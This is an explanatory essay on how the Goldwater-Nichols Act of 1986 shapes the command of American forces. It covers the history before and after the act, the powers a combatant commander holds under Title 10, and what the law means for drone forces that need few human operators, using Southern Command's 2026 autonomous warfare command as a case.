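# The Goldwater-Nichols Act and the Command of Automated Forces

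## How American forces were commanded before and after 1986

The *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* settled who commands American forces in the field. The U.S. Congress wrote it when any large use of force required the cooperation of thousands of people. In September 2026 the Pentagon proposed a new command for autonomous and robotic systems, which need far fewer people. This raises the question of what each part of the 1986 arrangement holds in check, and whether that check still works when a force has few human operators.

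The American armed services include the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Air Force and, since 2019, the Space Force. Each recruits and trains its own people, buys its own equipment and has a senior officer, the service chief, at its head. The services belong to three military departments, each run by a civilian secretary, with the Marine Corps in the Department of the Navy. The secretaries report to the Secretary of Defense, also a civilian, who reports to the President. The service chiefs also meet as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under a Chairman.

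None of these officers directs a war. That work falls to the combatant commands, headquarters that command forces from several services. Inamete (2022), in *The Unified Combatant Command System*, counts eleven of them. Seven cover regions, such as Southern Command, and four cover functions, such as Special Operations Command. A four-star officer, the combatant commander, heads each one. Take a destroyer in the Persian Gulf. The Navy bought the ship and trained the crew, but the head of Central Command, who may well be an Army general, decides what the ship does there. (Older documents mostly speak of "unified commands", meaning combatant commands with forces from more than one military department.)

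### From the Second World War to 1953

This division of labor is fairly recent. According to *Has It Worked?* (Locher, 2001), the public preferred a fractured military for the country's first 150 years. James Locher led the Senate staff work behind the act, so he wrote this history as a participant on the winning side. The War Department fought on land and the Navy Department fought at sea, and their missions seldom overlapped. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Joint Chiefs of Staff in February 1942, mainly so that American officers could work with the British chiefs, who already sat as a committee.

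The American chiefs chose to act only by unanimous agreement. At one meeting they discussed a British proposal to move steel from battleships and heavy cruisers to convoy escorts and landing craft. Admiral William Leahy, who presided, remarked that the vote looked like three to one. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, answered that the Joint Chiefs did not vote on matters in which the Navy had an interest. According to Locher, the chiefs more or less followed King's principle until 1986.

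After World War II, President Harry Truman wanted one department with one military chief. The Navy and the Marine Corps fought the plan, at first on principle and later out of fear that they would lose their aircraft and their land missions. Congress took their side, in part because members worried that a President with a well-organized military would gain the upper hand over the legislature. Scattered authority also gave members more bargaining power over which district got a shipbuilding contract or a battalion. Congress had therefore chosen some of the disorder that later reformers attacked, partly as protection against the executive.

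The National Security Act of 1947 placed a Secretary of Defense with few powers and a small staff over three nearly independent departments for the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. It gave the Joint Chiefs a legal basis but no chairman. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress on Reorganization of the Defense Establishment*, called the result "little more than a weak confederation of sovereign military units". In 1949 Congress turned this structure into the Department of Defense, gave the Secretary more power and added a non-voting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

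Dwight Eisenhower had commanded the Allied forces in Europe, and as President he tried twice to unify the services. Eisenhower (1953) told Congress in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan 6 of 1953* that the defense establishment needed immediate improvement. *Organizational Development of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1942-2022* (Holmes, 2022), an official history, explains that Eisenhower removed the Joint Chiefs as a body from the chain of command, and the Secretary of Defense named one military department as "executive agent" for each combatant command. The aim was to route authority through accountable civilians.

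An order now went from the President to the Secretary of Defense, then to the civilian secretary of a service such as the Navy, then to that service's chief, and finally to the commander in the field. In an emergency, the service secretary delegated strategic direction and the conduct of combat to the service chief, who issued orders in the Secretary of Defense's name. The plan was meant to strengthen civilian control, but it left a single service to pass orders to the field commander.

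### The law of 1958 and the directive that blunted it

Five years later, Eisenhower had come to judge his own scheme unreliable in peace and unusable in war. Missiles had cut warning times, and he was tired of mediating disputes. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that in January 1958 he told Republican congressional leaders that he often had to settle ones the Defense Department should have settled itself. He wanted Congress to appropriate all defense money to the Secretary of Defense and to give the Secretary control of appointments and promotions.

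In his message to Congress that April, he argued for a short chain of command. He said that every extra headquarters between the President and the field commander invited delay and blurred responsibility, and that "when military responsibility is unclear, civilian control is uncertain." By this reasoning, concentrating command helps civilian control, because a civilian can hold one commander to account more easily than a committee. Some legislators drew the opposite conclusion and saw the proposals as an attempt to make Congress give up part of its own control over defense. This disagreement runs through most of the later arguments about the 1986 act.

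Eisenhower got most of what he wanted in the Defense Reorganization Act, which he signed on August 6, 1958. The act took the service secretaries and chiefs out of the operational chain of command and gave combatant commanders full operational command of the forces assigned to them. The services remained responsible for organizing, training and equipping those forces.

On December 31, 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy issued a revised Directive 5100.1, which set out responsibilities within the department. Under it, the President's orders went to the Secretary and then "through the Joint Chiefs of Staff" to the combatant commanders. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011) treats those words as the source of the ambiguity about the Joint Chiefs' role, since Congress had not put them in the chain of command. The material in Holmes suggests that the ambiguity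 began earlier. Eisenhower wanted the Joint Chiefs to serve as the Secretary's staff for directing the commands, with every order going out under the Secretary's authority. General Nathan Twining, the Chairman, told a House committee that one aim of the reform was to make the Joint Chiefs the "directing agency for the field commands".

But apart from the Chairman, the Joint Chiefs were the service chiefs, so an order that no longer passed through the Navy Department still went to the Navy's senior officer. The Joint Chiefs also acted by consensus. A proposal inside the Joint Staff, the officers who worked for the chiefs, went through five levels of review, and any service could in effect block it at each level.

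The services had more control at lower levels of command. Each combatant command consisted of "component commands", one for each service, and each component commander depended on his parent service for his career, budget and equipment. General David Jones, who had led the air component in Europe before he became Chairman, said that he had two bosses there, the Air Force chief and the combatant commander. He said the Air Force chief had "nine times the influence" because that chief assigned his people and controlled his money. Admiral William Crowe, a later Chairman who had led a combatant command, recalled that he could reach the forces in the field only through component commanders, who could go around him to their own service chiefs.

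In 1970, a panel appointed by President Richard Nixon and his Secretary of Defense judged the unification of command more cosmetic than real. It recommended relieving the Joint Chiefs of all their operational duties, but this was not adopted. In a paper on the history of the directive, the Department of Defense (2020) acknowledges that the services resisted reforms that might diminish their authority throughout the second half of the twentieth century.

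Law and practice therefore differed for more than two decades. The services' control was a kind of check, because a chief who disliked a plan could delay or weaken it. It is unclear whether this restrained the use of force in any way a citizen would value. Jones and Locher's examples are quarrels over steel, budgets and missions, and none involves a chief who used the veto to stop an unlawful order.

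### Iran, Beirut and Grenada

Reformers drew their evidence from three operations in the early 1980s. In the first, in April 1980, a force from several services set out to rescue 53 Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters were to meet transport aircraft at a desert site called Desert One. Only six arrived, and one of those then broke down, leaving too few to continue. As the force withdrew, a helicopter hit a C-130 transport carrying fuel, and eight servicemen died. The survivors abandoned the remaining helicopters with secret documents on board.

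The military had six months to prepare, but no existing headquarters could run such a raid. The units trained separately and met for the first time in the Iranian desert. The senior officer at the site later counted four commanders there, none of them identifiable by sight, with radios that did not work together. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, testified that the force was oddly composed because every service wanted a part in it. The command arrangements explain the confusion at the landing site and the lack of joint rehearsal, but mechanical failures in the helicopters stopped the mission.

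The bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983, which killed 241 American servicemen, bears more directly on command. The Marines formally belonged to European Command, whose headquarters wanted better security for them. Its deputy commander, General Smith, said afterwards that they really worked for the Navy's component in Europe, and that European Command could advise on antiterrorism training but could not order it. *Goldwater-Nichols at 30*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service study, cites his account along with reports that the Navy was sending orders to the carrier group off Lebanon through its own chain of command. The European commander was responsible for the troops' safety but lacked full authority over them, and an investigation found that thirty-one units had gone to Beirut without his knowledge.

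In the same month American forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a Marxist coup, to bring out American students and other citizens. They succeeded, but the services had not coordinated their assault plans, and nobody had named a single commander for the ground forces. Army units could not radio the ships that were supposed to support them. Some officers flew out to the USS *Guam* and borrowed a Navy radio, but could not use it because they lacked the Navy's clearance codes. One officer reportedly used a calling card at a pay phone to call his headquarters in North Carolina. Troops used tourist maps. Navy aircraft mistakenly hit a mental hospital and, two days later, an Army brigade headquarters, wounding 17 American soldiers.

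Some of the problems in Grenada came from procurement rather than command. The services had bought incompatible radios, and a combatant commander with full authority on the day could not have changed that. The Senate staff who studied the operation attributed both the procurement and command problems to the services still behaving as largely independent agencies, even inside a combatant command. That explanation is plausible, and Beirut supports it well, but the staff were building a case for a law.

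### Four and a half years of argument

General Jones began the campaign on February 3, 1982, when he told a House hearing on the defense budget that money and weapons would not be enough without a better organization. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, was testifying alongside him and had not expected this. Jones had tried to change the system from within and was a few months from retirement. He described the Joint Chiefs as a committee in which each service held a veto, and he pointed out that a service chief could hardly argue for giving money to a rival service. General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief, replied in print that Jones did not go far enough.

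By the summer of 1983, the supporters of reorganization among the Joint Chiefs had all retired, and their five successors opposed it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cared about rearmament and thought reorganization a distraction, and the Reagan administration officially opposed reform late in 1982. The Navy and the Marine Corps fought hardest against it, as they had in 1947. They believed it would damage the services' ability to wage war, and Navy Secretary John Lehman warned of a "Prussian-style general staff". The House passed a bill in August 1982, but John Tower, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, blocked reform in the Senate. Only minor changes became law in 1984.

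Tower retired at the start of 1985. His successor as chairman, Barry Goldwater of Arizona, made reorganization his priority and worked with Sam Nunn of Georgia, the committee's senior Democrat. In October 1985 they published a 645-page staff study by Locher's team with 91 recommendations. Some were deliberately extreme, a tactic Nunn had devised to make the real bill look moderate. The staff proposed abolishing the Joint Chiefs and floated the idea of ranking combatant commanders above the service chiefs.

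President Ronald Reagan, meanwhile, had appointed a commission under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. Holmes writes that the White House hoped this would reduce the criticism. Instead, the commission added to it in February 1986 by recommending a stronger Chairman and more power for the combatant commanders, much as Goldwater and Nunn did. In April, over Weinberger's objections, Reagan urged Congress to act.

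The House passed its bill by 383 to 27 on November 20, 1985, and the Senate voted 95 to 0 in May 1986, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. The margins reflect how thoroughly Goldwater and Nunn had built support beforehand, though the Pentagon opposed the law to the end. Negotiators merged the two versions in September, and the resulting bill carried the names of Goldwater and Representative William Nichols of Alabama, who had led the effort in the House. Reagan signed the act on October 1.

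### What Congress wanted and what it changed

Congress listed eight purposes in the act:

- to reorganize the department and strengthen civilian authority in it
- to improve the military advice that the President, the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council receive
- to place clear responsibility on combatant commanders for their missions
- to make the commanders' authority "fully commensurate" with that responsibility
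- to give more attention to strategy and contingency planning
- to use defense resources more efficiently
- to manage officers in joint posts better
- to make military operations more effective and the department better run

Civilian authority is the first of the act's eight purposes. The reformers worried that the services could outmaneuver the Secretary of Defense, so the congressional report on the final bill declared that the Secretary held "sole and ultimate power" in the department over any question that the Secretary took up. Wills (2024), in *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?*, objects that civilian control was never in doubt, because the Constitution places it in Congress, and that nobody made clear in the 1980s what threatened it. He has a point about the rhetoric. None of the eight purposes addresses the danger that the Secretary or the President might misuse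 a force that obeys promptly. To curb the services' independence, the act gave more power to those two offices and to the combatant commanders below them.

Congress wrote into law a chain of command that runs, unless the President directs otherwise, from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander. This left one official between the President and the commander in the field, down from three under the 1953 plan. The military departments must assign their forces to the combatant commands, except those they need for their own functions, such as recruiting and training. Only the Secretary can authorize moving a force from one command to another, and forces operating in a commander's region normally come under that commander. These rules address nearly all the command problems seen in Beirut. Congress also gave the commanders broad powers over operations, organization,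 discipline and the choice of subordinates.

The Chairman took over the Joint Chiefs' collective role as principal military adviser to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council. He also gained a new Vice Chairman to help him and control of the Joint Staff. The service chiefs can still submit dissenting views, which the Chairman must pass on. He outranks every other officer, but the law bars him from commanding any of the armed forces. The President may, however, transmit orders to combatant commanders through him.

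The act left the services as force providers. They recruit, train, equip and maintain the units that combatant commanders, the force employers, use in operations. As Locher describes it, the military departments now existed solely to meet the commanders' needs as far as practicable. The services kept their budgets and training schools, and with these some of the influence that Jones had felt in Europe, but their chiefs lost any place in the chain of command for combat.

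Nearly forty years later, most analysts think the act made American forces better at fighting together but did much less to improve how the Defense Department spends money. The 1991 Gulf War won over many early opponents. In 2001 Locher, who had helped write the law, gave it A grades for military advice, the commanders' authority and operations, a B-minus for civilian authority and a D for the use of resources. Wills, who is far more critical of the act, still thinks its changes to operational command have worked and should stay. He adds that they did not win the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan, and that the joint system has yet to face an opponent of equal strength.

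## What a combatant commander may do without asking anyone else

The changes to operational command that Wills would keep are mostly in two sections of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces. Section 162 covers which forces a combatant commander gets and who gives that commander orders, and Section 164 covers what the commander may do with them. govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the government's edition, prints both sections with their amendments since 1986.

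### The seven command functions

Section 164 lists seven "command functions", which a combatant commander holds "unless otherwise directed by the President or the Secretary of Defense". The broadest is authoritative direction over all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics. Without authority over logistics, a commander could tell a Navy squadron where to fly but could not send it the Army's fuel, and could keep it flying only until its own fuel ran out.

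The commander also prescribes the chain of command inside the command, so a Marine colonel can report to an Air Force general or directly to him. He organizes the forces and may put units from several services under a new headquarters, such as a joint task force. He assigns command functions to subordinates, for instance by putting one air officer in charge of every aircraft in the region, whichever service owns it.

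Congress gave the commander the power to employ forces in the same terms as the power to organize them, "as he considers necessary to carry out missions assigned to the command". He has wide legal freedom to decide how to carry out a mission, but he cannot choose the mission, which comes from the President, or from the Secretary with the President's approval.

The combatant commander's powers over people are narrower. No officer can take a command directly under him without his agreement, unless the Secretary waives the rule in the national interest. The commander evaluates each of these officers. He can suspend any officer assigned to the command but can only recommend reassignment. He can also convene courts-martial. He coordinates and approves what the mission requires in training, equipment, internal organization and discipline generally, and the military departments do the rest. Of the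 two things General Jones had seen the Air Force chief control, people and money, the act gave the combatant commander a real say over people.

A less noticed provision of section 164, as printed by govinfo, requires subordinate commanders to follow the combatant commander's procedures when they communicate with the rest of the department on matters within his authority. He can also require them to tell him about their other exchanges. This stops them from bypassing him to reach the service chiefs, a practice Admiral Crowe had complained about. An officer uneasy about an operational order therefore has no guaranteed way to raise it with his service chief, although other laws protect complaints to Congress and to inspectors general.

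Section 164 favors giving commanders more authority. The Secretary must ensure that each commander has enough to command effectively, and a commander who thinks he has too little must promptly tell the Secretary. No one has a similar duty to report that a commander has more authority than a mission needs. Congress amended the section in December 2025 to require notice when a President removes a commander, but the seven functions are unchanged in the reprint in CustomsMobile's *Commanders of combatant commands*.

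### Which powers the commander can delegate

Military doctrine calls the whole set of powers in section 164 combatant command authority. Only a combatant commander holds this authority, and he cannot delegate it, though he can delegate two smaller sets of powers within it.

Operational control is the authority to organize and employ forces, assign tasks and set objectives. It does not normally include authority over logistics, discipline, internal organization or unit training. A combatant commander can delegate it to a subordinate commander, such as the head of a task force. Tactical control is narrower still, covering only the detailed direction of movements and maneuvers for a particular task.

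A task force commander with operational control of a squadron of attack drones can split it between two islands and give each half a new mission. A ship's captain with tactical control for one night can tell the drones where to fly for that night's task, but cannot reorganize the squadron or give it a different job afterwards. Neither officer can take over the squadron's maintenance budget or rewrite its training program. The combatant commander remains responsible for all of it, however much he delegates.

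### What has to come from above

The President and the Secretary control how many drones and ships a combatant commander gets, because he owns none himself. In 1986 Congress told the military departments to assign "all forces" to combatant commands, with some exceptions. A 2016 amendment changed this to "specified forces", which the departments assign as the Secretary directs. All other forces stay with their departments. The Secretary can also allocate a unit to a commander temporarily, for one operation or a set period. Some regional commands, including Southern Command, have few permanently assigned combat units and depend on these temporary allocations.

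The commander normally needs an execute order, which turns a decision by the President or the Secretary into a military operation, to use the forces in an attack. The Chairman usually issues this order on the Secretary's behalf, but he only transmits it and has no say in whether it goes out.

An execute order states the mission and names the forces that may take part. It can limit the operation to certain waters or countries, certain kinds of target and a set number of days. It can also reserve some decisions for higher officials. For example, a commander may be allowed to hit a radar site on his own judgment but have to call the Secretary before hitting anything in a city. In 2004 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld signed a standing order for raids against al-Qaeda in fifteen to twenty countries. The New York Times, which disclosed the order in 2008, reported that raids on targets in Somalia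 still needed at least the Secretary's approval, and those in Pakistan or Syria needed the President's.

How much a commander may do without asking therefore depends heavily on how his orders are written, even though Section 164 stays the same. A narrow order for a single night leaves him little more than the choice of method. A standing order that describes the enemy loosely and has no end date can let him decide on individual strikes for years.

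Rules of engagement also limit when, against whom and with how much force a commander's forces may act. A combatant commander can tighten these rules for his own forces, but he needs permission to use measures that the Secretary has reserved. Self-defense is the main exception to all these limits. Any unit commander may defend the unit against an actual or imminent attack without waiting for an execute order.

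The funding provisions do not let an ordinary regional commander buy a fleet. Under section 165, the military departments administer and support the forces they assign, subject to the commander's authority. Section 166 requires the Secretary to send Congress a separate budget proposal for some activities of each combatant command, which may include joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations. The Secretary chooses these activities after consulting the Chairman. The chapter headings in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 6—Combatant Commands* (2018) also list a separate source of funding through the Chairman.

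### A strike by 300 drones

Suppose a regional commander must destroy an enemy's radars and missile launchers in one night with 300 one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets and explode. The Air Force owns 200 and launches them from land, and the Navy owns the other 100 and launches them from ships.

A strike of this size is hypothetical, but the weapons exist. Central Command announced the deployment of the first American squadron of one-way attack drones in December 2025, and one of its drones has taken off from the deck of a Navy ship. According to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), a Pentagon office delivered more than 25,000 systems to that command's region during 2026. That figure includes defenses against drones, so it does not show how many systems could be used in an attack. *Sea drones strike Iranian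 port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) describes Central Command sending three unmanned boats against a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran.

With the same drones and the same plan in 1985, the President would have approved the strike and the Secretary would have directed the Joint Chiefs to send the order. The Joint Staff would have drafted it, and each service could have held it up at each level of review. The Navy might have wanted a larger part for its ships, or the Air Force might have objected to an admiral directing its launch crews. Once the chiefs agreed, the order would have gone to the regional commander, who would have passed it to his Air Force and Navy component commanders. Either of them could have taken his doubts to his own service chief, who controlled his next job.

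Under the 1958 law, none of these service officers had a legal right to block the strike. They could delay it and bargain over who took part, but a President who insisted could overcome their resistance. In April 1986, for example, six months before Reagan signed the act, Air Force bombers from Britain and Navy aircraft from two carriers struck Libya on the same night.

Under the act, the strike would go roughly like this:

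1. The Secretary assigns or allocates the drones and their crews to the regional commander. If some of them are with another combatant command, its commander can protest, but the Secretary decides.
2. The regional commander's staff writes the plan and chooses targets within the mission, and military lawyers review it.
3. The President approves the operation, and the Secretary has the Chairman issue an execute order with its limits on area, targets and timing.
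4. The regional commander sets up a task force, picks its head from among the officers available and gives that officer operational control of both groups of drones.
5. The head of the task force orders the launch, and the crews carry it out.

In step 4 the commander uses four of the section 164 powers at once, without needing any service's agreement. The table below compares who could stop the strike. A person has a legal veto if the operation lacks authority without their consent, and a practical veto if they can stop or delay it, whether or not the law allows them to.

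| Who | 1985 practice | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| President | Legal veto | Legal veto |
| Secretary of Defense | Legal veto, unless the President overrules it | Legal veto, unless the President overrules it |
| Service chiefs | Practical veto, through consensus and staff review | No place in the chain; some influence through crews, parts and munitions |
| Chairman | Practical influence as one member of the committee | Advises and passes on the order; no veto |
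| Regional combatant commander | Commands in law, with a weak hold on the components | Commands in law and in practice, unless superiors direct otherwise |
| Air Force and Navy component commanders | Practical veto, with a service chief behind them | Must obey lawful orders; can delay at the risk of suspension |
| Launch crews | Practical veto if enough of them refuse | The same |

The legal vetoes are nearly the same in both columns. The act mostly removed practical vetoes, by making them risky to use. A component commander who stalled in 1985 had a patron in Washington, but today his superior can suspend him and give the task to someone else. The act left the crews' practical veto in place, and its strength depends on how many crews the strike needs.

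The President could also bypass a reluctant regional commander, because section 162 sets out the chain of command "unless otherwise directed by the President". The same words would let the President bypass the Secretary. The President is therefore the only official whose agreement these two sections strictly require. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but strike orders do not pass through it in either year.

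### Southern Command builds its own drone command

In 2026 one regional commander exercised the power to organize over automated forces. Southern Command (SOUTHCOM) is responsible for American military operations in Central America, South America and the Caribbean. On April 21, SOUTHCOM (2026) announced that its commander, Marine General Francis Donovan, had "directed the establishment" of a SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command (SAWC). SAWC is an organization inside Southern Command, not a combatant command itself. It is also distinct from AutoWarCom, the Pentagon-wide organization that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced five months later (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

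The announcement cites no statute for Donovan's decision. It refers to the strategies of the President and the Secretary and to Southern Command's own "imperatives". The natural legal basis is section 164, which lets a commander prescribe the chain of command and organize forces as he considers necessary. Creating a full combatant command requires more steps. When President Donald Trump created Space Command in December 2018, he signed a memorandum under section 161 of Title 10 and directed the Secretary to notify Congress. Section 164 requires neither step when a commander sets up a headquarters below his own.

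Donovan had less freedom to fill the new headquarters. The announcement named no units, size or starting date. It said Southern Command would work with the services and with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for buying and fielding drones, to identify the expertise and equipment that SAWC needed. DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who spoke of "a deliberate and phased approach" and of compliance with policy. The same article reports that the Defense Department requested $54.6 billion for the Pentagon group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times what the group received the year before. If Congress provides the money, it will go to that group, which Donovan does not run.

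Some of the equipment had appeared by October. *U.S. Deploys Cutting-Edge AI Drones and Autonomous Vehicles at Guantanamo Bay* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Southern Command had made the naval base there SAWC's first training and mission support site. Its pictures showed the Corsair, an unmanned boat about 24 feet long that can carry up to 450 kilograms at more than 35 knots. *El Comando Sur despliega los primeros sistemas de guerra autónoma* (Sardi) describes a site for training teams, testing autonomous systems and applying lessons from operations. Southern Command and Panama's coastal forces also planned to use more Corsairs in Panamanian waters (Smith, 2026, *U.S. SOUTHCOM and Panama Bolster Maritime Drone Deployment in Panamanian Waters*). The deployment is small so far, but Central Command had used the same type of boat against the Iranian facility in July, so a Corsair that patrols for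 smugglers can also carry out an attack if ordered to.

SAWC's stated missions are to disrupt drug cartels and networks that the government calls narcoterrorist, and to respond to large natural disasters. DefenseScoop also expected its drones to support maritime patrols, interdiction and lethal strikes. In the podcast interview *What Does SOUTHCOM’s New Autonomous Warfare Command Herald?*, Donovan and Evans (2026) discussed moving drones beyond tactical trials and connecting them to strategic effects, with new ways for the command "to see, decide, and act" across the region. In October Donovan told Wilder Alejandro Sanchez of Breaking Defense that autonomous systems were "not just for testing anymore" and were "taking the fight to the enemy". He also wants a drone built for rivers, to find out how traffickers use the rivers and where they hide their boat assembly sites, according to Newsroom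 America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Donovan was already making decisions about lethal force in the region. Three days after the April announcement, a joint task force struck a vessel that SOUTHCOM attributed to designated terrorist organizations. SOUTHCOM said the task force acted "at the direction of the commander". By that account Donovan ordered the individual strike, but the wording does not show who had approved the campaign or what limits its execute order contained. There is no sign that SAWC took part.

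Joint Task Force Southern Spear had begun at Southern Command's direction about six months earlier. In August the command replaced it with a new task force for the Western Hemisphere (Oliverio, 2026, *SOUTHCOM replaces Southern Spear with Western Hemisphere task force targeting criminal networks*). Southern Command had thus set up a task force, founded a drone command and replaced the task force within ten months. SOUTHCOM's *Innovating for Today's Challenges* describes SAWC and its plans to streamline command and control as part of transforming its "force structure".

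Donovan may well have cleared all this with Hegseth, who could have stopped it at any point, but no law required the consent of a service chief or another combatant commander. SAWC is good evidence that a regional commander can decide who controls automated forces in his region and can change that arrangement quickly. It is weaker evidence about how many machines he can gather, because the services and the Pentagon still supply them.

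### Authority and answerability

The best argument for this authority is the bombing in Beirut, after which it was hard to say who had failed. A commander who must answer for a result has to control the means. Otherwise he can blame the service that withheld a unit, and the service can blame his plan. Eisenhower had made the same argument about civilian control.

Drones strengthen this argument in some ways. Three hundred drones flying at once in airspace shared with crewed aircraft need one plan and one person who can call them back. If two services ran separate halves of the strike under different rules, they could hit the same target twice or shoot down each other's aircraft. Giving a service a veto would do little to prevent this.

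The worry is that a commander doesn't need the agreement of any equal. Everyone whose consent the law requires is in a single chain of command. The officers most like outsiders are on the commander's own staff, because section 164 reserves positions of responsibility there for officers from every service with significant forces in the command. They can object in planning meetings, and some will, but they work for the commander, who can suspend them.

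Accountability to a superior works well against a commander who is careless or exceeds his orders, because the superior wants to find out and can act. It does much less when the superior wants the misuse. A commander who answers only to the President and the Secretary of Defense has no one above him pressing him to refuse an improper order from them. He must still disobey a plainly unlawful order, but whether he does depends on his judgment alone, because no second officer of the same rank has to sign the order.

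For most of the act's history this mattered less, because even a commander with complete legal authority had to work through ship's companies, air wings and brigades. His powers to organize forces and assign functions let him choose which subordinates take part. With crewed forces, he could leave out a doubtful colonel but could hardly leave out a doubtful brigade. If a few dozen people can launch the 300 drones, he can use the same powers to choose nearly all of those people.

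## The Chairman: one adviser in place of a committee

The Chairman relays the execute order for a strike but cannot stop it. He influences the decision earlier, when he advises the President and the Secretary of Defense on the plan. Before 1986, five officers gave that advice together, and many who received it found it nearly useless.

### Advice that five officers could agree on

The Chairman and the four service chiefs gave advice as a body, in wording that all five could accept. Locher reports that James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, called this advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". Dean Acheson, Truman's Secretary of State, is said to have compared the chiefs to an old lady who didn't know what she thought until she heard herself talk.

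The Congressional Research Service attributes the trouble to the committee's design. The service chiefs had the conflict of interest that General Jones described, and the Chairman had no deputy or staff of his own. The officers of the Joint Staff answered to all five chiefs, and few had any training in working across the services.

Few officers wanted such jobs, because their own services watched them there for signs of disloyalty. In the mid-1980s Navy, joint duty was the "kiss of death" for a career. General George Crist, who led Central Command, told Congress that no officer had volunteered for any of the thousand posts at his headquarters. A Secretary of Defense who wanted usable military advice often asked his civilian staff instead.

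Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary at the time, disagreed and said the chiefs' advice was uniformly good. He was fighting the bill, so his praise is weak evidence by itself. Wills defends the chiefs better by pointing out that it is hard to tell bad advice from advice that a civilian did not want to hear. A President can also learn something from agreement among rivals, but he learns less if each rival has first bargained over his own service's share, as the chiefs often had.

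### What replaced the committee

Section 151 of Title 10, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), now lists seven advisers besides the Chairman: the Vice Chairman, the five service chiefs and the head of the National Guard Bureau. As principal adviser, the Chairman consults them but can give his own view without anyone's approval.

The Chairman also has the Joint Staff, whose duties and procedures he prescribes under section 155. He picks its officers from lists that the military departments must draw from each service's most outstanding people. He can suspend an officer and recommend reassignment, which the department must carry out promptly.

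The new Vice Chairman stands in when the Chairman is away. He must come from a different service, so one service cannot hold both posts for long. Since 2021 he has served a single four-year term that starts in a different year from the Chairman's, and he cannot later become Chairman or take any other military post unless the President waives the rule. With no further post to seek, he has less reason to please anyone, although the President can still offer him a waiver.

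One less famous change gave civilians more direct influence over contingency plans, which the military keeps ready for possible wars. Before 1986, according to Locher, the Joint Chiefs let no civilian except the Secretary see a finished plan. The officers who drafted the plans had to guess at the political assumptions. The act required the Secretary to issue written guidance for them and gave his under secretary for policy a part in reviewing the finished plans.

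### The fear of a general staff

Opponents of the act saw a threat in a single senior officer with a large staff. They compared it to the Prussian, later German, General Staff, whose officers joined young after a hard selection, spent much of their careers in staff work and wrote the country's war plans. The General Staff placed its own members beside the field commanders, and from 1883 its chief could speak to the monarch without going through the war minister.

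The German General Staff's power over civilians came largely from planning. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II hoped that France might stay out of the war and asked to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The staff had prepared only one railway timetable, for a deployment to the west. Two years later, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the army's high command and came to dominate the government.

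Congress already had this history in mind in 1949, when it declared in an amendment that it did not intend to create a single chief of staff over the armed forces or an armed forces general staff (quoted in Lovelace, 1996, *Unification of the United States Armed Forces*). The 1986 act gave the Chairman far more influence but kept the prohibition. Under Section 155 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Joint Staff "shall not operate or be organized as an overall Armed Forces General ..." and has no executive authority, so its officers can draft an order to a combatant commander but cannot issue one.

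Other rules keep the staff's officers from becoming a separate, permanent group. They come in about equal numbers from the Army, from the Navy and Marine Corps, and from the Air Force and Space Force. They may serve for at most four years and may not return for two years after leaving, unless the Secretary approves an exception. Most therefore go back to a service that controls their next promotion. The staff may have no more than 2,250 people, of whom no more than 1,500 may be active-duty military. The Chairman serves at the President's pleasure, and section 152 bars him from command.

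These limits guard against the Prussian precedent fairly well on careers and command. They are weaker on planning, since the act made the Chairman responsible for preparing strategic plans and gave him the staff to do it. They also loosen when the danger is greatest, because the limits on tours lapse in wartime or during a national emergency declared by the President or Congress, and the ceilings on size lapse in wartime and rise by 15 percent in an emergency. Section 155 does not specify what kind of emergency is enough, and the United States has had at least one declared emergency in force since 1979, mostly as a legal basis for sanctions.

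John Lehman, the former Navy Secretary, was still unpersuaded in 1995, charging that the new Joint Staff was moving gradually toward the old German system. But unlike the German staff, which had authority in the field through its own officers, the Joint Staff has no authority there. A Chairman who tried to direct a war against the wishes of the Secretary of Defense would need combatant commanders to obey someone the law places outside their chain of command.

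### The other chiefs' right to disagree

A service chief who objects to the Chairman's advice has three outlets under section 151:

- He can submit a dissent to the Chairman, who must present it at the same time as his own advice.
- He can advise the President or the Secretary himself, after first informing the Secretary and the Chairman.
- He can make recommendations about the Defense Department to Congress, after first informing the Secretary.

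None of these lets a chief delay a decision. The Chairman must set up procedures so that dissents do not unduly hold up his advice. The rules also depend on a chief knowing what the Chairman is about to say. As first written, the act required the Chairman to consult the chiefs as he considered appropriate, and Lovelace objected in 1996 that this let the Chairman leave them out altogether. He wanted Congress to require consultation on every issue that might affect the services. In 2016 Congress changed the wording to "as necessary", which is firmer but still lets the Chairman judge what is necessary.

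The same 2016 law gave the chiefs the right to advise on their own initiative and removed an older duty to advise when the President or Secretary asked. Combatant commanders have no equivalent right to have a dissent forwarded. They report directly to the Secretary, so they can complain to him, but the Chairman decides how much of the "range of military advice and opinion" to pass on to the President.

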